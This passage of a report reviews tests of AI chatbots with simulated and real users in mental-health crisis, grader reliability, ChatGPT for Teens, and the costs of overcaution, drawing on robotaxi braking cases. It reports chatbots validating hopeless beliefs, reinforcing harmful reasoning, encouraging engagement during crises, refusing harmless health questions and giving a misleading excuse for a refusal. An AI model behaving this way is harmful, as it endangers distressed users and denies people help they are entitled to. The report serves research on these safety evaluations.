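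ChatGPT may not have had all of this history when it replied, so the second column shows what a well-informed adviser could have avoided, not necessarily what ChatGPT overlooked. The volunteers were crowdworkers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan. The scores measure risk, and there is no record of whether anyone came to harm.

The share of ChatGPT conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 reversed the trend in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations and fewer refusals by newer models as possible causes. Each conversation takes the score of its worst reply, so a longer one has more chances to be rated high-risk.

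### Four tests with simulated users

Researchers can't use real histories to put the same crisis to several assistants, so they need simulated users. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 models in conversations with simulated patients and compares its test with an earlier one, VERA-MH. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called MIRROR-Eval and includes the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on making the simulated users more varied.

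| Test | Who plays the user | Who grades the assistant | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | A language model with a clinical persona | An LLM judge | Suicide risk |
| K-Bench | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse |
| MIRROR-Eval | Gemma 3 | GPT-5.4 | Suicidal thoughts and suicidal plans |
| SimAI | A specially trained Qwen3 model | Scores from an earlier study's framework | Delusions and related dangers |

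VERA-MH uses 90 conversations of 20 turns each and covers models from three providers. Vowels and colleagues report that its judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

K-Bench tests every model on the same 200 cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns. In 160 of the cases, the simulated patient is in danger, sometimes in more than one way, and the danger can emerge gradually. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, at 96 out of 100, and the lowest score was 52. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 99.

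Nearly every model responded supportively. The models differed most in risk exploration, which means asking about things like how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Scores for this averaged 80 and ranged from 22 to 93. A model with a low score could therefore sound caring without finding out whether the person was safe.

GPT-5.5 comes top on K-Bench but meets the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations with scattered cues, because the two tests set different tasks. In K-Bench, the patient has come to talk about their difficulties, so the assistant only has to decide how to respond. In the Oxford script, the user is planning a weekend away, and the assistant has to decide whether to bring up their difficulties at all. A model can be good at the first task and poor at the second, so a high K-Bench score is weak evidence of how well it will respond to users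 who mention their distress only in passing.

The Oxford study turned reasoning off, so GPT-5.5 might have done better on its script with reasoning on, but results from K-Bench give no strong reason to expect it. Vowels and colleagues compared 30 pairs of K-Bench entries that differed only in how much the model reasoned before replying. More reasoning improved the risk score in nine pairs and lowered it in 21, by 0.6 points on average. Instructions to act like a therapist also had mixed effects, raising one small IBM model's score by 18 points but lowering the score in 37 of 61 pairs.

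### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested products through the interfaces that ordinary users see. Gemma 3 simulated six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each person had suicidal thoughts in some conversations and a suicide plan in others. GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behaviour in the 960 conversations, such as validating a hopeless belief or discouraging contact with other people. One reply could receive several flags. The table shows how many 20-turn conversations had at least five.

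| Product | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85% to 93% |

The Character.AI character presented as a therapist had the highest rate of the three, at 93%. Nearly half of the conversations with the safest assistants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, contained at least one flag.

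Assistants that recognised a crisis did not always respond safely. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, but almost as many of its conversations had five or more flags. When the simulated user went from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations with five or more flags rose from 65% to 100% for Grok and fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5. The companion apps listened without judging but seldom referred users to crisis services. At the first stage, they scored 5% on the study's measure of referral, compared with 83% for the general assistants.

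The simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts openly, which should have triggered the duty to refer them to a crisis service if the New York and California laws on companion chatbots had applied. Both sets of results depend on the version a company was running at the time, and companion apps can change without notice.

### Are simulated users as erratic as real ones?

None of these studies shows that simulated patients resemble real at-risk users. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found a large overlap. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anybody who showed signs of risk, so the comparison covers only simulated patients who were in no danger. The other 160 cases were not compared with real conversations.

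Liao and colleagues gave each simulated user a fixed stage of crisis. In pilot runs, most conversations had settled down by about turn 15. Real suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, and people often deny them. A simulated user instructed to state a plan is easier to recognise than a patient who is hiding one.

SimAI is designed to generate this variety from a map of the person's thoughts, feelings, behaviour and circumstances. One link might run from anxiety to avoiding friends, and another from loneliness back to anxiety. Some links start out hidden but can emerge in conversation, so the simulated person can disclose different things in different conversations, much as a real person might open up only when asked the right question.

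To train it, the researchers first taught one model, the Observer, to draw such a map from a patient's profile. A second model, the Actor, then played the patient in several conversations. The Observer redrew the map from each conversation, and the researchers trained the Actor towards the conversations whose maps were closest to the original. This rewards behaviour that fits the patient's psychology without prescribing the exact words.

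Li and colleagues measured variety by running the same patient several times and comparing what came up. If A and B are the sets of behaviours in two runs, the difference between them is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the share of all the behaviours that the two runs do not have in common. If one run includes insomnia and drinking and the other insomnia and missed work, they share one behaviour out of three, so the difference is 0.67. SimAI averaged 0.97. That sounds impressive, but the plain model it was built from, given only the patient's profile, already scored 0.94. There was also no figure for real patients, so nobody can tell from these scores whether 0.97 is too little variety or too much.

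Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients for 15 minutes each. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.6 out of 5, but rated it lower for staying in role than the best rival (3.9 against 4.5). Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour can look less consistent. If so, choosing simulators that seem consistent would favour patients more predictable than real ones. A good rating from professionals also doesn't show that a simulated patient behaves with an AI assistant as a real one would.

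The researchers then used SimAI to test three older models in long conversations with 42 simulated users. GPT-4o was the riskiest, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, and Gemini 3 Pro fell between them. GPT-4o's failures included reinforcing a user's harmful reasoning and encouraging them to act on it. Psychologists had found similar failures when they played the users themselves, which is some evidence that the simulator exposes real weaknesses.

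Even a perfectly realistic simulator would miss rare behaviour in a small test. Suppose one at-risk user in 200 reacts in a way that an assistant handles dangerously. In 200 independent conversations, the chance that nobody reacts that way is

0.995^200 ≈ 37%.

A simulator that rarely departs from typical behaviour would raise the chance further. Developers can reduce the problem by adding unusual reactions, as Chen's team did with pedestrians who stop or turn back halfway across the road. They would then have to weight the results by how common each reaction is, but for people in distress those figures mostly don't exist.

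### How good are the graders?

K-Bench has the most detailed check of an LLM judge. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations, and each conversation received at least three ratings. The judge matched their consensus on 94.2% of items, while any two clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did.

That comparison flatters the judge, because a consensus is a steadier target than one other person's opinion. Suppose every item has a yes-or-no answer and each clinician gets it right with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

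q² + (1 − q)².

This equals 89.4% when q is about 94.4%, so a typical clinician would match the correct answer about as often as the judge matched the consensus. Under these simplified assumptions, the judge is roughly as accurate as one clinician, which is still useful because it can grade thousands of conversations.

High agreement can also reflect easy questions. The judge matched the clinicians on every item about clinical judgement, but models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on that part of the test, so a grader that passed every answer would probably have done almost as well. Agreement was lower on the severity of suicide risk, which determines whether a gentle suggestion is enough. The judge matched the clinicians' consensus 77.5% of the time, and pairs of clinicians agreed with each other 65.7% of the time.

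The check on MIRROR-Eval's judge, GPT-5.4, was weaker. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, and at least five of them accepted all but two. This supports the rubric but does not show that GPT-5.4 applied it correctly, because the experts did not grade the conversations.

Clinicians may also want different things from a reply. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to the person's culture. No judge can match all three, so developers would have to decide which approach they want before a score means much.

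The two studies with models in common allow a rough check on whether AI judges favour their own company's models. Peart and colleagues used a Claude judge and Liao and colleagues used an OpenAI one, but both studies ranked Claude Sonnet 5 above GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 above Grok 4.3, when users' distress was plain. If each judge had strongly favoured its own company's models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 would probably have swapped places between the studies.

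### ChatGPT for Teens

The most important test for minors used accounts set up as teenagers' accounts. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, adds instructions, classifiers and settings to ordinary ChatGPT. Teenagers can't turn off its filter for sensitive content. Under its rules, the assistant must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

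Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, so they would learn of a crisis through these controls only if they received an alert.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts before and after, which makes this one of the few direct tests of whether a new safeguard changed anything. Other updates to ChatGPT in the same weeks could also have affected the results.

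Some protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it for now. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people chatting but still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even during a crisis.

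The most worrying result is still that more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no parental alerts. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a reliable system. If each account had a one-in-five chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting none from 13 accounts would be only about 5%.

OpenAI disputes the findings and says the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny. The objection has some merit if the safeguards use patterns of behaviour that a tester's account lacks. It is less convincing for the alerts, because a real teenager whose parents have just linked a new account would also have little history. The institute's funding doesn't obviously bias it against the company, since the OpenAI Foundation supports the institute, according to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*.

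OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing its own data on how often a serious disclosure on a linked account leads to an alert and how long the alert takes to arrive.

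## When does caution do harm?

Caution does harm when it injures somebody or drives away the person it should protect. Investigators have counted road crashes and injuries that followed needless braking. The evidence on conversations is mostly people's own accounts of cautious replies that made them feel shamed or abandoned, and few studies have measured what people did after such replies.

### Sudden braking and blocked traffic

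In 2024, the US regulator NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after motorcyclists rear-ended two of its cars that had braked suddenly, according to Fortune's *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024). NHTSA eventually linked hard braking by Zoox cars to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, so the caution hurt people in the group it is mainly meant to protect. Zoox issued a recall in March 2025, saying its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

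A longer investigation covered Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* says NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes with four injuries, or about one crash for every 760 reports. Some of those stops may have been necessary, so that figure is not a crash rate for needless braking.

Braking gently is much safer for whoever is behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed. The one in front brakes at a rate a, and the driver behind reacts after t seconds and brakes at a higher rate b. If both cars are still moving when their speeds match again, the gap between them has shrunk by

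abt²/(2(b − a)).

When a car travelling at 30 mph brakes at 2 m/s², the gap to the car behind shrinks by about 3 metres if the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 20 metres to avoid a collision.

Crash statistics can make automated cars' caution look more harmful than it is. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Abrupt braking could produce this imbalance, but so could rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

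Crash rates per mile help to separate the two explanations. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with human driving in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, so the true difference could be anything from 65% less often to 3% more often. These figures show no sign that Waymo's caution has increased rear-end collisions, but they don't cover Zoox or Cruise.

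An overly cautious car can stop and block the road, which is a street version of the freezing robot problem. Axios' *Why GM's self-driving robotaxis are facing a federal probe* (2022) reported that NHTSA's new investigation of Cruise covered cars that became immobilised in traffic. The investigation found no crashes linked to inappropriate stopping, but a crash count doesn't include delays to the people behind, who might include an ambulance crew. Preventing blockages also has risks. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses.

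### Do pedestrians learn to step out?

If automated cars always yield, people may start walking out in front of them. If a cautious car halves the chance of hitting each person who steps out, but twice as many people step out, it will hit as many people as before. People might also keep this habit on streets full of human drivers.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey in Australia in which 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. In a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles, which it also describes, 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of an automated car. However, they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car in the near lane gave way while a human-driven car was approaching in the far lane. This result is more worrying, because an automated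 car that gives way could encourage someone to step in front of a human-driven car that doesn't stop.

In earlier experiments on real roads, researchers made ordinary cars look driverless. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) reports that people felt less comfortable crossing in one of these experiments and crossed much as usual in two others. Trust can grow quickly, though. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), people trusted automated cars more after a virtual-reality crossing experiment.

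*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants in these experiments may learn to expect the car to stop every time, and so step into the road immediately. A survey or a short session can't show whether pedestrians in cities with robotaxis have become less careful over months or years.

### Refusals and helpline messages

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.6 and professionals' averaged 4.1, both close to neutral. Most of the examples came from online posts, which tend to describe bad experiences.

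In the interviews, some users described much stronger reactions. One felt shame when a chatbot would not discuss a subject. Another told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A third was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice had been right. He lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, so he could act on it.

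The remark about alcohol shows how an assistant can withhold harmless health information. A general answer about drinking and ageing would have carried little risk. Refusing may also just send people elsewhere. One interviewee switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's health suffered.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the damage from abrupt refusals "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that rejecting someone in severe distress could increase the physical danger they face. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and does not test it.

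Many people also don't want to use the helplines that assistants recommend. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. Helplines do reduce immediate risk for people who call, but a reply that only recommended a helpline would have been little use to most of this group. Because everyone in the sample had chosen a chatbot, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, the study probably understates how willing other people are to call.

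Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89% of them, and most of those people approved. But these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of people contacting someone they trusted.

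Generic or repetitive replies were associated with worse outcomes, such as stronger urges to self-harm. These correlations come from self-reports, and people who felt worse may have remembered the replies as worse. The survey also shows the danger of too little caution. More than half of participants said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief.

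*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how long chatbots keep suggesting help to someone who keeps refusing it, using 150 scripted conversations per chatbot. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down help up to ten times and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first. One then almost always stopped after the first refusal, while another usually continued through all ten. Newer versions stopped sooner. The test doesn't show which approach does more harm, because a scripted user can't leave in frustration.

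### Alerts, scanning and age checks

People may avoid disclosing something because they fear what will happen next. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that being hospitalized would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees avoided 988, the US crisis line, partly because a call could bring the police to the door. Crisis lines do sometimes trace a caller's location and send officers. A professional in the same study said clients sometimes stop confiding in her after she has had to report their suicidal intent.

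Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary supportive reply helps 20% of the people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and that alerting someone else helps 30%. Alerts then help more people only if more than two thirds of those who would have disclosed still do so. An operator that counts only successful alerts would not notice the people whom alerts deterred from disclosing.

An alert can also go to the wrong person. About 40% of the crises that Ajmani and colleagues studied began with a distressing event in a relationship. One respondent's only support was her boyfriend, but she said, "It was him I was having problems with." Adults can choose their trusted contact, but a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be unable to avoid alerting the parent they have just fought with. The respondents were all adults, so the study is only indirect evidence about teenagers.

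Any alert system has to scan everyone's messages, including those of users who are in no danger. Automated scanning is less intrusive than having a person read every chat, but a reviewer still has to read some of the conversation before confirming an alarm. If only one alarm in eight is correct, as in the earlier example, most of the private conversations that reviewers read will be from people who were not at risk.

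Age checks can burden adults in distress too. TechRadar suggests that late-night use may make ChatGPT more likely to take an adult for a teenager. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., so the misclassified adults could include people in crisis. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel than send a selfie to prove their age. Such anecdotes don't show how many people leave or how many were in distress.

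### Clinicians disagree about the right reply

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the three psychiatrists mentioned earlier rated 360 AI replies. Although they had practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on ADHD.

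The psychiatrist who cared most about engagement worried that a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat and not try again. The one who stressed culture wanted the assistant to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for how well they set boundaries. When the psychiatrist who put safety first gave a reply 4 for boundaries, the one who stressed culture nearly always gave it 2, so an average of 3 would match neither view.

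More precise criteria may help. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters who used criteria developed with clinicians agreed substantially about replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. But the raters weren't experts in the field, and they may have agreed because they had no clinical philosophy of their own.

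### Is it wrong to treat someone as fragile?

Caution can wrong a person without injuring them. If an assistant withholds an answer from a capable adult because of a diagnosis, it puts a guess about a group ahead of that person's judgement. On this view, the wrong remains even if withholding such answers as a rule helps other people, so a designer can't treat it as just another harm to weigh against the benefits.

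A diagnosis is also a poor guide to whether someone is in danger now. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people chosen for recent mental health problems. Of these participants, 95% had been diagnosed with a mental health condition at some point, but only 37% had thought about killing themselves in the past year. Even in this group, an assistant that treated everyone with a diagnosis as suicidal would be wrong about most of them.

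One reply to this objection is that mild safeguards can apply to everyone. A car can slow for every pedestrian near a school without anyone being labeled as disabled, and a helpline link can always be visible without implying that a particular user is unstable. This works well when the safeguard is a small burden, but badly for stronger measures. Demanding identification from every adult, for example, would avoid singling anyone out but would burden them all.

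Universal advice can also exclude people. A disabled woman interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that suggestions such as taking a walk outside had "a lot of ableism built in" and could make distress worse. She used chatbots to save her limited energy for the people she could be with. This is one person's view, but it shows that advice meant for everyone can assume a healthy body.

Another reply is that a system can respond to what someone says or does. Taking a stated suicide plan seriously is not stereotyping, and neither is slowing down for a man staggering along the kerb, because the driver is reacting to how he moves. Age is a harder case. The law already treats children differently, and a toddler can't consent to the risks of traffic, but the objection has more force for a 17-year-old asking a health question.

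Teenagers' views are mostly missing from this research. The surveys by Tang, Ajmani and Varadarajan and their colleagues included only adults. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed youth mental health advocates rather than teenagers, and advocates can describe what they see but can't say how a particular teenager would feel about an alert to a parent.

Adults at higher risk were less keen on being handed over to someone else. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. On a scale from −3 (keep talking) to +3 (give crisis resources or hand over to a human), the average was 1.30 for people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 for people who had them, and 0.07 for those with at least two signs of high risk. People at higher risk may know more about the downsides of escalation, or they may be less willing to accept help because of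 their distress. The survey data can't separate these explanations, so their preferences deserve weight but don't settle what an assistant should do in an emergency.

### Lowering the price of caution

A graded response reserves the most disruptive actions for the strongest evidence. A car can slow gently before it brakes hard. An assistant can acknowledge what someone has said and then offer crisis resources, which was the most popular reply in Varadarajan and colleagues' ranking. Immediately connecting the person to a human divided opinion, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last.

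Asking before acting can prevent some needless refusals. Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before it refused. One professional described asking clients to rate their intention to act from 1 to 5, with a stronger response for higher numbers. Another suggested asking whether the person would rather call or text a helpline, a choice that leaves them some control.

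Users also need to know the rules in advance. Therapists often explain at the start when they would have to break confidentiality, and an assistant could likewise explain when it would send an alert. One interviewee felt better about a chatbot that said it was "still learning" to discuss a subject than about one that flatly refused. But that statement is misleading if the chatbot is really refusing because of a company rule, and participants in the study by Varadarajan and colleagues rated honesty about limitations as more important than warmth.

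Mistakes should be easy to correct. An adult mistakenly put in teen mode needs a quick way out that doesn't require a photograph, and a person whose message the assistant misread should be able to explain and continue the conversation. Correction helps less after a police visit or a rear-end collision, so actions that can't be undone need stronger evidence.

Developers can sometimes reduce both needless stops and missed hazards at once. NHTSA says Cruise's software fix for unexpected braking included improvements to perception, prediction and planning. Simply making the cars brake less readily would have prevented some needless stops at the risk of not braking for real hazards.

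Developers have to publish missed cases and false alarms together to show whether a change has reduced both errors or traded one for the other. Suppose two assistants have the same number of users. Assistant A misses 50 at-risk users and needlessly interrupts 20,000 other people, while assistant B misses 100 and needlessly interrupts 2,000. A looks better if the developers publish only the missed cases, but B does less harm unless missing an at-risk user is at least 360 times as bad as a needless interruption.
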